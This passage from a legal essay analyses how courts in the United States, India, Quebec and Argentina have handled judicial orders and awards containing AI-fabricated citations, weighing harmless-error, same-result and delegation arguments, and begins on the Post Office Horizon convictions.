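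Judges have since endorsed part of this. Buchanan wrote that relying on fake cases is "fundamentally incompatible" with an informed exercise of discretion and can hinder review. The Georgia appeal court had already treated the difficulty of review as decisive. Mixon's rule would also be simple to apply, because an appeal court would only need to establish that the authority is invented and that the decision rests on it. Judges who knew that any such order would be overturned would have a strong reason to check drafts before signing them.

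Citing an invented case does not necessarily make an order impossible to review. A real case that the judge badly misread is no better a guide to the law, and appeal judges routinely review decisions of that kind by consulting the correct law. A missing transcript, an absent explanation or a discretion that belongs to somebody else more often prevents review. These problems can occur without invented cases, and vice versa.

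The Georgia Court of Appeals gave an example in June 2026, five weeks after the decision on Payne. Three Black former school principals had sued their district for race discrimination, and their lawyer drafted the order that the trial judge signed. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman) quotes the appeal judges' finding that the order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant* ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the judges held the district immune from some of the claims and reversed on that ground. Immunity was a question of law, so they could decide it themselves whatever the order contained. A court could presumably uphold an order in the same way if it reached the right legal answer with a fake citation.

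Automatic reversal would also fit awkwardly with California law. The state's constitution contains a harmless-error rule, which voters adopted in 1911 and which now covers civil cases, with exceptions for only a few kinds of error. A judge's failure to give a statement of decision is not one of them. It would be strange to reverse automatically when a judge gives an invented reason for one of her conclusions, but not when she ignores a request for any explanation. Mixon's supporters could answer that a missing explanation leaves the appeal court uninformed, while a false one misleads the court and the public. That may be true of people who read the order before anyone exposes the invention, but an appeal court deciding whether to reverse already knows that the reason was invented.

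The strongest reply is that a correct result should stand because the winner is entitled to it. Suppose a tenant wins back her deposit under a clear statute, and the judge's clerk then adds an invented case to the order. Under an automatic rule, the landlord gets a second hearing, the tenant pays for a lawyer or goes without one, and she wins again a year later. She did nothing wrong and gains nothing from the court's concern for its integrity. The case is different when the winner's own lawyer introduced the invented authority, as in the Georgia divorce, because the winner's side caused the expense. A rule based on who introduced the fabrication would be fairer than one that treats both winners alike.

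An automatic rule could also encourage parties to keep quiet about errors. Baron Parke's old rule gave defence lawyers a reason to want errors in the record, and a party who spotted an opponent's invented case would have the same reason to say nothing until she saw whether she had lost. The dispute over Kyra is an extreme example, because the lawyer who drafted the order was working for the loser. If that order had been set aside automatically, a losing lawyer could have obtained a fresh hearing for her client by drafting the order badly, though nobody suggested that Torres's lawyer had done this on purpose. Forfeiture deals with the problem, and combining it with an automatic rule would work better than using either alone. Nothing in Mixon's argument rules out forfeiture, because a defendant can lose even the protection of structural error by failing to object in time.

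Courts could keep most of the advantages of Mixon's proposal without making it automatic. They could cancel any order that relies materially on invented authority when the decision depended on disputed facts or discretion, and answer the question themselves when only one legal answer is possible. The party defending the order would have to show that the answer was inevitable. Apart from Payne, the outcomes of the Georgia and California appeals fit this approach fairly well, though no court has stated it as a rule.

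### Has any court called such an order harmless?

No known American ruling has upheld an order that materially relied on invented cases on the ground that the error was harmless. The order about Kyra was upheld only because of forfeiture, so a headline such as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* could mislead someone who reads no further. The absence of such rulings doesn't prove that judges reject that reasoning. A court that finds a decision plainly correct may uphold it without mentioning a false citation, particularly if neither side has noticed it, and most trial orders never reach an appeals court.

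The first such ruling will probably involve a legal question and an invented case cited alongside real ones. Suppose an order dismissing a late claim cites the statute, two real decisions and one fake. The fake added nothing to the conclusion, so the order would be upheld under both the effect test and the same-result test. A court that refused to uphold it would have to openly adopt something like Mixon's rule. An order that cited only the fake but reached the only answer the statute allows would be harder to judge, because the two tests would give different results.

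Meanwhile, judges have concentrated on keeping invented cases out of orders. Eight days after the ruling on Kyra, the Californian judges added a note to their opinion, which appears in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*. The state already expected judges who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify the results, including material that others prepare for them. This standard seemed to cover only judges and staff who use the software themselves, and the judges stressed in the note that those who don't use it must check lawyers' draft orders just as carefully. In Atlanta, a trial judge's order, the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026), covers proposed orders as well as briefs and applies to people without lawyers.

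Certification could also help if a false citation gets through. If the rules require a signed statement about who checked the citations, an appeal court can more easily tell who introduced the invented case and whether the other side had a fair chance to object. The court would still need the judge's oral ruling, her notes or an earlier draft to find out whether she relied on the citation. In the divorce and dog disputes, nobody could produce even a transcript of the hearing.

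## Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch: fabrications in a judge's own order

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal case from Mississippi, the fabrications came from the judge's chambers, unlike those in the Georgia and California appeals, which came from a lawyer.

The case concerns House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law of April 2025 against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. It bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training, keeping offices or courses that promote certain "divisive concepts", and giving preference in hiring based on race or sex. Schools that repeatedly break the law can lose state money. In June 2025, teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued, arguing that the law violated their constitutional rights, and asked Judge Henry Wingate to block it while the case went on.

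An American judge can do this in two stages. A temporary restraining order usually lasts a few weeks and often rests on very little evidence. A preliminary injunction normally lasts until the case ends, and the judge grants it only after hearing from both sides. At either stage, the plaintiffs mainly have to show that they are likely to win and that, without the order, they will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair.

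### The restraining order and its replacement

Wingate issued the restraining order on 20 July 2025. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) describes what the Fifth Circuit later found in it. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two officials nobody had sued in those roles. It stated without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory", "institutional bias" and two other things that its text doesn't mention. It also cited declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who, the appeal judges wrote, "may not even exist".

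A wrong name in the list of plaintiffs changes little if the real plaintiffs could bring the same claims. The false quotations mattered more because they concerned what the law prohibits, which affects how likely the plaintiffs were to win. The declarations and cancelled programmes also mattered more because they were supposed to be facts about the law's effects.

Both sides noticed the errors, according to Magnolia Tribune, and the state raised them with Wingate two days after he issued the order. He replaced it on the public docket with a corrected version that carried the original date. The state then asked him to restore the first version, marked as superseded. It argued that the case would probably go to the Fifth Circuit, which would need a complete record, News From The States reports. Wingate refused on 1 August. He blamed "clerical errors" and wrote that "no further explanation is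 warranted", according to Our Tupelo's *Federal judge to decide if Mississippi DEI ban should be indefinitely blocked*.

The corrected version still blocked the law and still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Virginia and nearby states. The mistake was not hard to find. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that the judge had referred to cases that did not appear to exist, and Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned this citation that month.

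Wingate gave a fuller explanation only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about AI. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers to questions, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". The draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review, a failure he called "a lapse in human oversight".

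If that account is right, the fabrications in the first order may not have persuaded Wingate of anything, because the draft went out before the usual review. But then the parties received reasons that came from a clerk and a program, and nobody outside his chambers knows what his own reasons were. The Cartagena judge could at least point to a complete argument that he had written without ChatGPT. Wingate's account does little to explain the corrected version, which he had every reason to check.

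### The injunction that reached the Fifth Circuit

The restraining order was due to expire on 17 August 2025. Before then, Wingate heard two days of argument and testimony from educators, parents and students (Stribling, 2025, *Judge to decide fate of Mississippi's DEI law*). He granted the preliminary injunction later that month, blocking parts of the law indefinitely, and in September the state appealed the entire injunction.

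The appeal therefore concerned the injunction, not the restraining order. Some news reports confuse the two. Star-Herald, for example, describes Wingate's use of AI and the resulting inaccuracies as if they concerned the injunction. By contrast, ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the AI errors to the restraining order, which it notes came before the injunction. All the specific fabrications that journalists have reported from the appeal judges' opinion were in the restraining order or its corrected version.

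On 22 October 2026, in appeal No. 25-60496, three judges of the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction, sent the case back and told the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign it to another judge. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and they did not sanction Wingate.

Judge Jerry Smith's opinion criticised both the fabrications and what he considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, an ordinary legal error that judges also make without AI. A judge who grants an injunction on a wrong view of the law abuses her discretion, so the misreadings could have been enough to vacate this injunction even if the clerk had not used Perplexity.

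Smith did not fully separate the two kinds of error. He called the proceedings as a whole a "botch job" and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". On that wording, the misreadings may have been Wingate's own or may have come from a program. Appeal judges can correct them either way, since they can read the precedents themselves. The source matters more for predicting what Wingate would do if the case returned to him. A judge who misreads cases because of his convictions will probably do it again, while one who trusted a bad draft may not.

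No reported passage of the opinion explains how the errors in the restraining order could have affected the injunction, but there are at least two plausible ways. Wingate or his staff could have reused passages from the July order in August, which anyone could check by comparing the texts. Or he could have come to the August hearing already committed to a result he had reached partly on false material. That is much harder to check, since comparing the texts would not reveal it.

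### The question at oral argument

According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the judges at the appeal hearing asked why the panel should leave the order in place, and whether it could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision.

This is an effect test. It is demanding for the plaintiffs, who were defending the injunction, because they would lose whenever the judges were unsure about the effect. It resembles the "fair assurance" rule in Kotteakos, a criminal case. Under the usual approach to civil appeals, which Sanders describes, the state would instead have had to explain how the false citations had hurt it.

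The plaintiffs could reasonably have answered that the hearing may have fixed many of July's factual errors. By August, Wingate had real witnesses in place of the four declarants, and he could read the actual text of the law. The plaintiffs would have had more trouble with *Cousins*, because an invented precedent distorts a judge's view of the law, and two days of testimony from teachers and parents would not have corrected that.

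The published accounts of Smith's opinion don't show that he decided whether the fabrications changed the outcome. He may not have needed to, given the legal errors he found. The case is therefore poor authority for the claim that an appeal court must set aside a decision containing fabrications even without proof of harm, and even weaker authority for the claim that the fabrications were harmless.

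The appeal judges could examine the first order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate had removed the original from public access, and Smith wrote that the court was "grateful" and "lucky" to have the copy. If a judge can replace a faulty order without a trace, nobody can later apply an effect test, because the evidence of what the judge first relied on is gone. Granting the state's request to mark the original as superseded would have solved this with little effort.

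### Why the case went to a new judge

The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment an extraordinary power and rarely uses it. Earlier examples mostly involved a judge's behaviour towards one side. Punch and Jurists' *Johnson v. Sawyer* (1997), a short abstract of that ruling, attributes the reassignment to a judge's "flagrant and abusive interference" in the proceedings. ABA Journal's *5th Circuit criticizes federal judge for alleged sexist remark about simpler times* describes a fraud prosecution that Judge Lynn Hughes of Houston had dismissed. The appeal court revived it and ordered a new judge after Hughes allegedly told a female prosecutor that things were simpler when lawyers wore "dark suits, white shirts and navy ties".

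The circuit's case law contains two tests. The stricter one weighs three things:

- whether the original judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside views or findings that the appeal court has rejected
- whether a new judge is advisable to preserve the appearance of justice
- whether the change would cause waste and duplication out of proportion to what it gains in apparent fairness

The more lenient test requires only that an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found both tests satisfied.

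Neither test depends on whether the original error changed the result. Both mostly concern whether the parties can trust the judge's next ruling, so a judge could fail them after a harmless error, while one who made a decisive error but admitted it at once and corrected it thoroughly might well keep the case. Wingate's handling of the complaint probably hurt him as much as the fabrications did, because he declined to explain them, kept the original order out of view and left an invented case in the correction.

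Bringing in a new judge would be less disruptive here than in *H. C. v. Contreras*. The case has not gone to trial, a replacement can read the transcript of the August hearing, and the dispute depends much more on what a statute means than on which witness to believe.

Wingate gave his explanation only after a senator asked for it, which weakens the objection that reassignment will teach judges to hide their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit was also uneasy about AI in chambers when nobody had pointed to an error. In February 2026 a different panel, which included Judge Kurt Engelhardt, who later joined Smith's opinion, remarked on a trial judge's interview with the Wall Street Journal about using AI in his work. The panel did not know whether he had used it in the case under appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the panel's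 warning that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment. Proof that the AI made no difference would not remove that worry, because it concerns appearances.

### One judge's reservation, and what happens next

The third judge on the panel, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders a new judge. All three judges therefore agreed on the outcome, while the harsh language about Wingate and the guidance to his successor had two votes, enough for a majority opinion. In a three-sentence concurrence, Haynes stressed that the state must not stop teachers from teaching students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law on discrimination at work.

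The ten pages of guidance explain how the next judge should read House Bill 1193. According to ABC News, the majority read the bill as not covering scholarly activities or student groups, and rejected the plaintiffs' fear that it would ban lessons on civil rights, Martin Luther King or *Of Mice and Men*. McKenna Raney, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, welcomed this but called the limits of permitted discussion "murky".

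Raney told the Associated Press that the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, and that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline passed or the court refused. No petition had been reported by early December 2026.

### The CorMedix opinion

Wingate withdrew his first order on the same day in July 2025 that Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. In that opinion, issued in June, Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. The opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and included quotations that do not appear in the decisions he cited. Like Wingate, Neals explained the errors in October in response to Grassley. He blamed a law student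 working as an intern and said the student's school strictly prohibits the use of AI in internships. He then banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting, Bloomberg Government reports.

Misstating a real case's outcome can do more damage than inventing a case. If a judge writes that an earlier court let a similar lawsuit proceed when that court actually dismissed it, the real precedent favours the other side. A reader who confirms that the case exists may not check further.

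Withdrawing the opinion protected people outside the case, because lawyers elsewhere had already tried to rely on it. It also reopened the question, for the company and its investors, of whether the lawsuit could go ahead. As of early December 2026, there was no known report of how Neals or any other judge had answered that question, so we cannot yet tell from CorMedix whether a judge who removes the errors reaches the same result.

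### What a reissued decision can prove

A second ruling without the error may not show whether the error changed the outcome. Within days, Wingate issued a corrected restraining order that removed the invented parties, facts and quotations but reached the same result. The fabrications may never have mattered, or he may have edited the text without reconsidering the decision. The surviving citation to *Cousins* makes the second explanation more likely.

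When the same judge rules again, a changed result is stronger evidence that the error mattered than a repeated result is that it didn't. Suppose judges repeat their result 95 times in 100 when the error made no difference, and still repeat it 75 times in 100 when the error decided the case, because people dislike reversing themselves. Someone who began by thinking there was an even chance that the error was decisive should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent if the result stays the same, but raise it to about 83 percent if the result changes. These figures are invented, but the imbalance will exist whenever judges tend to stand by their earlier decisions.

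Even a changed result does not prove that the error affected the original decision, because the judge may have heard new evidence or better arguments in the meantime. New evidence also complicates the August injunction, in which Wingate blocked the law again. Because he had heard witnesses by then, the injunction is better evidence than the corrected order of what he would have done without the fabrications, but the witnesses also gave him reasons for blocking the law that he did not have in July.

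When the question is purely legal, the reasons in the new decision matter more than whether it reaches the same result. On a motion to dismiss like CorMedix's, a judge generally assumes the investors' allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow their claim. If a replacement opinion reached the June result with genuine authorities, it would pass the same-result test, and lawyers could check each step and conclude that the result was right. They still would not know whether the false quotations had influenced the opinion Neals withdrew.

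A new judge's disagreement with her predecessor on a matter of discretion doesn't show that he would have ruled differently without the error. In Mississippi, the new judge will also have the Fifth Circuit's ten pages interpreting House Bill 1193, which Wingate did not have in July 2025. If she refuses an injunction, the most likely reason may be that the majority's narrower reading has removed some of the plaintiffs' objections to the law. Her decision will therefore be very weak evidence of what Wingate would have done with an accurate draft.

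## India, Quebec and Argentina: three answers to machine-made reasons

In January 2026 an Indian judge upheld an order that relied on invented cases because he thought its result was legally correct. No American court is known to have done this. India's Supreme Court objected within weeks, and in July it adopted a rule that makes the result irrelevant. Courts in Quebec and Argentina also had to consider whether a decision-maker who lets a program write his reasons has delegated a job that only he may do.

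### Gummadi Usha Rani: four invented cases and a correct rule

Gummadi Usha Rani was a defendant in a property dispute in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports to the judge, and the High Court had told the commissioner to work with an official surveyor. The defendants asked the trial judge to strike out the report, saying that the commissioner had not worked with a surveyor and had colluded with the other side. The judge refused in August 2025 because they could raise these complaints at the trial. She cited four Supreme Court decisions that do not exist, including one whose reference gives the year as 1071.

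When the High Court asked for an explanation, the trial judge said that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references were genuine. She had looked for the cases only after that request.

In a 2026 ruling, Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari of the Andhra Pradesh High Court held that nonexistent citations do not invalidate an order if the judge stated the correct law and applied it correctly. A court should set the order aside if the stated rule is not the law, or if the judge misapplied it because of the AI tool. Tilhari checked the trial judge's rule against two genuine Supreme Court decisions, which treat a commissioner's report as evidence that the parties may contest. He added that the order caused no prejudice at that stage, because the defendants could still cross-examine the commissioner. The legal site Indian Kanoon lists the ruling under the wrong name, *Unknown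 vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*.

This is the right-result rule, and it suited the case fairly well because the main question was legal and the trial judge had postponed the factual dispute. But one of the genuine decisions also allows a judge to set a report aside or order a new inspection, so the law permitted more than one result. Tilhari did not consider whether the invented cases had influenced which one the trial judge chose.

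The defendants took the case to the Supreme Court of India. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another*, an order of 27 February 2026, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe said they were concerned about how the trial court had reached its decision, not about the decision itself. They wrote that relying on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, with legal consequences. They barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report for the time being, asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India for their views, and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist them.

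If relying on fake judgments is not an error, the harmless-error doctrine does not apply. But misconduct mainly concerns the judge, and the defendants wanted to know what would happen to the order. The justices did not answer that in February. In May they asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee, Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*. (Her report attributes the fake cases to a litigant, but the trial judge had told the High Court that they came from the judge's own use of AI.) No final ruling in the case was known by early December 2026.

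### Pooja Ramesh Singh: "no decision in the eyes of the law"

The same two justices settled the point in a different case. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, argued that a corporate restructuring had transferred the liability to a different company. The tribunal ruled for the bank in August 2024 and cited six precedents. The Supreme Court found that three did not exist. The other three were real cases, one cited under the wrong name, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted did not appear in them. The bank said in a sworn statement that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

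An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the problem and dismissed the director's appeal. It also reasoned, independently of the precedents, that a clause kept the guarantee in force if Essel merged with another company. A court applying Tilhari's approach would have had to consider whether that clause settled the case.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh Versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), the Supreme Court of India set aside both rulings without considering the clause. It held that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fake material had any bearing on it. Courts must set such decisions aside even if only "an iota" of fake material enters the decision-making process. The justices compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because both do their damage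 before anybody notices.

This goes further than James Mixon's proposal for automatic reversal in California, which would still require the decision to rest on the invented authority. It uses neither the effect test nor the same-result test. The judgment does not mention Gummadi Usha Rani, but it is hard to see how Tilhari's approach could survive it.

It is unclear how broad the rule is, because the justices wrote in one place of fake material that "enters the decision-making process" and in another of a decision "based on" it. Suppose a litigant files a brief with an invented case, and the judge mentions the case, rejects the argument for good reasons and rules against him. On the broader reading, the litigant could have the ruling set aside because of his own fabrication. The narrower reading avoids that result and fits the facts, since the tribunal had used all six citations to support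 its conclusion. The justices also left open whether a party can lose the right to complain by keeping quiet, as Torres did in the California dispute over a dog. If the ruling legally counts as no decision, a party's failure to object should not make it valid.

The justices tried to limit the burden on the bank, which had won twice and would now have to argue its case again. They told the tribunal to decide the application afresh, preferably within two weeks, and ordered both sides to leave things as they were until then. The tribunal may well favour the bank again. The justices expressed no view on that, and under their rule another win for the bank would not mean they had been wrong to cancel the tribunal's first decision.

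### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec: an arbitrator's missing sources

People who agree to arbitration hire a private decision-maker and give up almost every right of appeal. In Quebec, a court cannot annul an arbitrator's award for an error of law. It may do so only on a short list of grounds, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure.

Centre de Santé Osman, which provides housing for adults on behalf of Montreal's public health service, claimed about $1.2 million for a period before its first resident arrived. The health service gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement allowed 90 days to file a formal notice of disagreement, but Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, did not file one until August 2024. The agreement also required the two sides to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed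 the claim a month later because the notice was late.

Osman and ARIHQ asked a court to annul the award, arguing that the 90-day limit broke a mandatory rule of Quebec's Civil Code, which forbids people to replace the legal time limit for lawsuits with their own. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec rejected this argument in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Even if Jeanniot had misread the rule, that would not be a ground for annulment. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

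The claimants succeeded with their other argument, about Jeanniot's sources. To support his own reasoning he had cited one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award, and none could be found. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The closest real match for the award was a labour tribunal's ruling about a 30-day deadline set by statute, whereas Jeanniot had cited the award for a deadline set by contract. The only genuine cases he cited were in his summary of the parties' arguments. The health service objected that no expert had shown that he used AI. Sheehan answered that the claimants only had to show that he had more likely than not done so.

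The first of Sheehan's two reasons for annulling the award was improper delegation. The parties had chosen Jeanniot and were entitled to have him decide. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only his own opinion. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong, as an earlier Quebec ruling had observed. Arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators as long as they keep control of the reasoning. Since every source was invented, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

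The other reason was the breach's likely effect on the award. Under Quebec law, a minor irregularity that could not have affected the result does not justify annulment. A court must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the arbitration and how far it affected the award. The invented cases were central to Jeanniot's reasoning, so a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led him to reconsider. Sheehan found that the breach had probably affected the result significantly, and he gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

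The finding that the invented cases had an effect is less secure than it sounds. If Jeanniot had searched properly, he might have found the Court of Appeal's ruling on the 120-day notice, which supports his conclusion and which Sheehan himself relied on. But another arbitrator had decided the same question differently, so the outcome was not certain. Sheehan could not resolve this because the law forbade him to examine the merits. He could say only that the invented cases had mattered to Jeanniot's reasoning, which is an effect test. That rule normally protects awards, but here it also prevented the health service from saving the award by showing that it was right.

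Sheehan limited the ruling, saying that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a less important issue. He also suggested that on an ordinary appeal, where judges can examine the merits, a correct decision might stand despite a similar breach. That leaves room in Quebec for something like the right-result rule, which India's Supreme Court has ruled out.

### Esquel: a chatbot's sentence in a criminal conviction

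In November 2023 a burglar broke into a flat in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut. The case against the defendant rested mainly on footage from nearby cameras. A police officer recognised him in it, and an expert compared the images with photographs of him, his clothes and his grey Renault. Defence witnesses said he had been away at work. In June 2025 a judge convicted him of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

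Section IV of the judge's ruling rejected the defence's objections to the footage and the expert's report. Just above it was a sentence of chatbot output describing section IV as "ready to copy and paste". Neither side had complained about this text. The appeal judges found it while considering the defendant's arguments about the evidence, annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial.

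In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía, who voted first, gave several grounds:

- The judge had not disclosed that he used AI, and nobody knew what he had asked it, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning.
- He had not supervised the tool properly, because he had signed a ruling with the chatbot's sentence still in it.
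- He had apparently given the chatbot the names of people involved in the trial, against the provincial courts' rules on AI.
- He had probably delegated the decision, which the code of criminal procedure forbids.

She also pointed to a line at the end of section IV suggesting that the judge had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid.

Estefanía treated these flaws in the process as sufficient and annulled the conviction without deciding whether the judge's answers to the objections were right. The chatbot had worked on an important part of the ruling, since Section IV dealt with the two most important pieces of evidence. But the leftover sentence is weaker evidence of delegation than she thought. The chatbot described the section as "re-edited", which suggests that the judge had given it an existing text to revise. He may have written that text himself, or the chatbot may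 have written it earlier in the same conversation.

Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares the annulment with Colombia's ruling T-323 and notes that both courts invoked the right to one's natural judge. They reached different results partly because the Colombian judge had disclosed his questions and could show an argument of his own.

The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The judges held that the code allows annulment only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or concretely harms a party, and they found neither. The rules on AI bind judges, but breaking them does not by itself annul a ruling. An appeal court should examine the reasons a judge published, not the tools he used to write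 them. Even if nobody can reconstruct how he wrote the ruling, that does not prove that a program replaced his judgment.

The defendant can still win his appeal. The Superior Tribunal sent the case to a new panel of the Esquel court, which must decide his original complaints about the evidence and could find that the footage was too weak to convict him. No decision by that panel was known by early December 2026.

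That makes the reversal easier to defend. The defendant's real grievance was about the evidence, and the annulment had left it undecided. Appeal judges can check the arguments in Section IV, and if those arguments are wrong, he can win on that ground. The reversal would have been much harder to justify if the chatbot had chosen which witnesses to believe, because an appeal court mostly defers to the trial judge on that.

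The Superior Tribunal, however, went further than it needed to, saying that deliberation is secret and that judges do not have to account for the material they use or discard. A defendant who must prove concrete harm therefore has no right to the information that might prove it. In Quebec, Sheehan drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same secrecy. He thought that an arbitrator who must deliberate in secret may not let anyone else shape his deliberations, and that entering a case into an AI tool could itself break his duty of secrecy.

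In August 2026 another Argentine court, an appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, took a similar view of AI in a lawyer's work. It found that a lawyer had left fragments of his exchange with an AI system in an appeal. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the judges held that using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment, and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and on whether anyone was harmed.

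### Delegation without proof of harm

Complaints about delegation and complaints about prejudice concern different wrongs. Suppose an arbitrator gives both sides' briefs to a chatbot and signs the resulting award without reading it. Every citation is genuine, the reasoning is sound, and most arbitrators would have reached the same result. The losing side cannot show prejudice on the same-result test, but it can still say that it agreed to be bound by a particular person's judgment and never received it.

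Like the rule in Chenery, this objection concerns who made the decision, not whether it was right. It is especially strong in arbitration, because the parties picked the decision-maker and gave up their right to appeal.

The main argument against treating delegation as a separate ground is that judges have always signed text that other people wrote. A judge who reads a clerk's draft, agrees with it and signs it has made the decision hers. The Superior Tribunal in Chubut applied the same idea to the Esquel judge and held that the appeal court should have accepted the reasons as his. This argument works if the judge read the draft and agreed with it. A signature alone doesn't show that, and the chatbot's leftover sentence in section IV is a reason to doubt it.

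It is hard in practice to prove who made a decision. Invented sources show that nobody checked the citations, but they are unreliable evidence that a chatbot decided the case. An arbitrator who decided the case himself and then asked a chatbot for supporting authorities could have produced the same five false references as Jeanniot. The judgment records no explanation from him, whereas the Colombian court had the judge's sworn account. An arbitrator who delegates the whole decision and then checks the citations leaves no such evidence. Sheehan's ruling partly avoids this problem because he also faulted Jeanniot for failing to review the result, and the false references are much better evidence of that.

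An American litigant had raised the same issue before Jeanniot issued his award. In April 2025 John LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT to write it and had therefore exceeded his powers, one of the few grounds for cancelling an award under the Federal Arbitration Act. No court is known to have ruled on the allegation, so *LaPaglia v. Valve* is not authority on whether using ChatGPT invalidates an award.

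LaPaglia's legal argument resembles the one that succeeded in Quebec, but the Quebec claimants could point to five references that anyone could look up. A party without such evidence has to argue from the award's style or how quickly the arbitrator wrote it, although people also write quickly and badly without AI.

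## The Post Office Horizon appeals: sorting many decisions made with one faulty system

The courts in Quebec and Argentina each examined a single decision. When one program feeds hundreds of decisions, someone has to work out which of them its faults undermined. The largest worked example concerns Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. Horizon was an ordinary program, not AI, that recorded sales and added up money, and its bugs were ordinary too. But hundreds of criminal convictions depended on it, and the courts and then Parliament reviewed them in very different ways.

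### How a shortfall became a conviction

Subpostmasters run most British post offices, often inside their own shops. From 2000 they had to use Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu. It recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office made the subpostmaster pay the difference, whatever had caused it. Subpostmasters could ring a helpline, but they could not dispute the figure in the program, and they could not start a new trading period until they had declared their accounts complete. Some used their savings or borrowed to pay. Others entered false cash figures to hide a gap they could neither explain nor afford, which is the crime of false accounting.

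When its auditors found a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster itself, since English law lets companies bring private prosecutions. It was therefore the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024) reports a government estimate that the Post Office had obtained 700 convictions and that other prosecutors had obtained 283 more using Post Office evidence.

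In a 2019 ruling on a civil lawsuit by several hundred subpostmasters and others, High Court judge Justice Fraser found 25 bugs in Horizon that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had done so with lasting effect. He also found that Fujitsu could change a branch's records without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that the change would look like the subpostmaster's own.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

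Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms. Baroness Chakrabarti recounted this history in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). This is the opposite of the American proposal to presume that an opaque AI system has malfunctioned.

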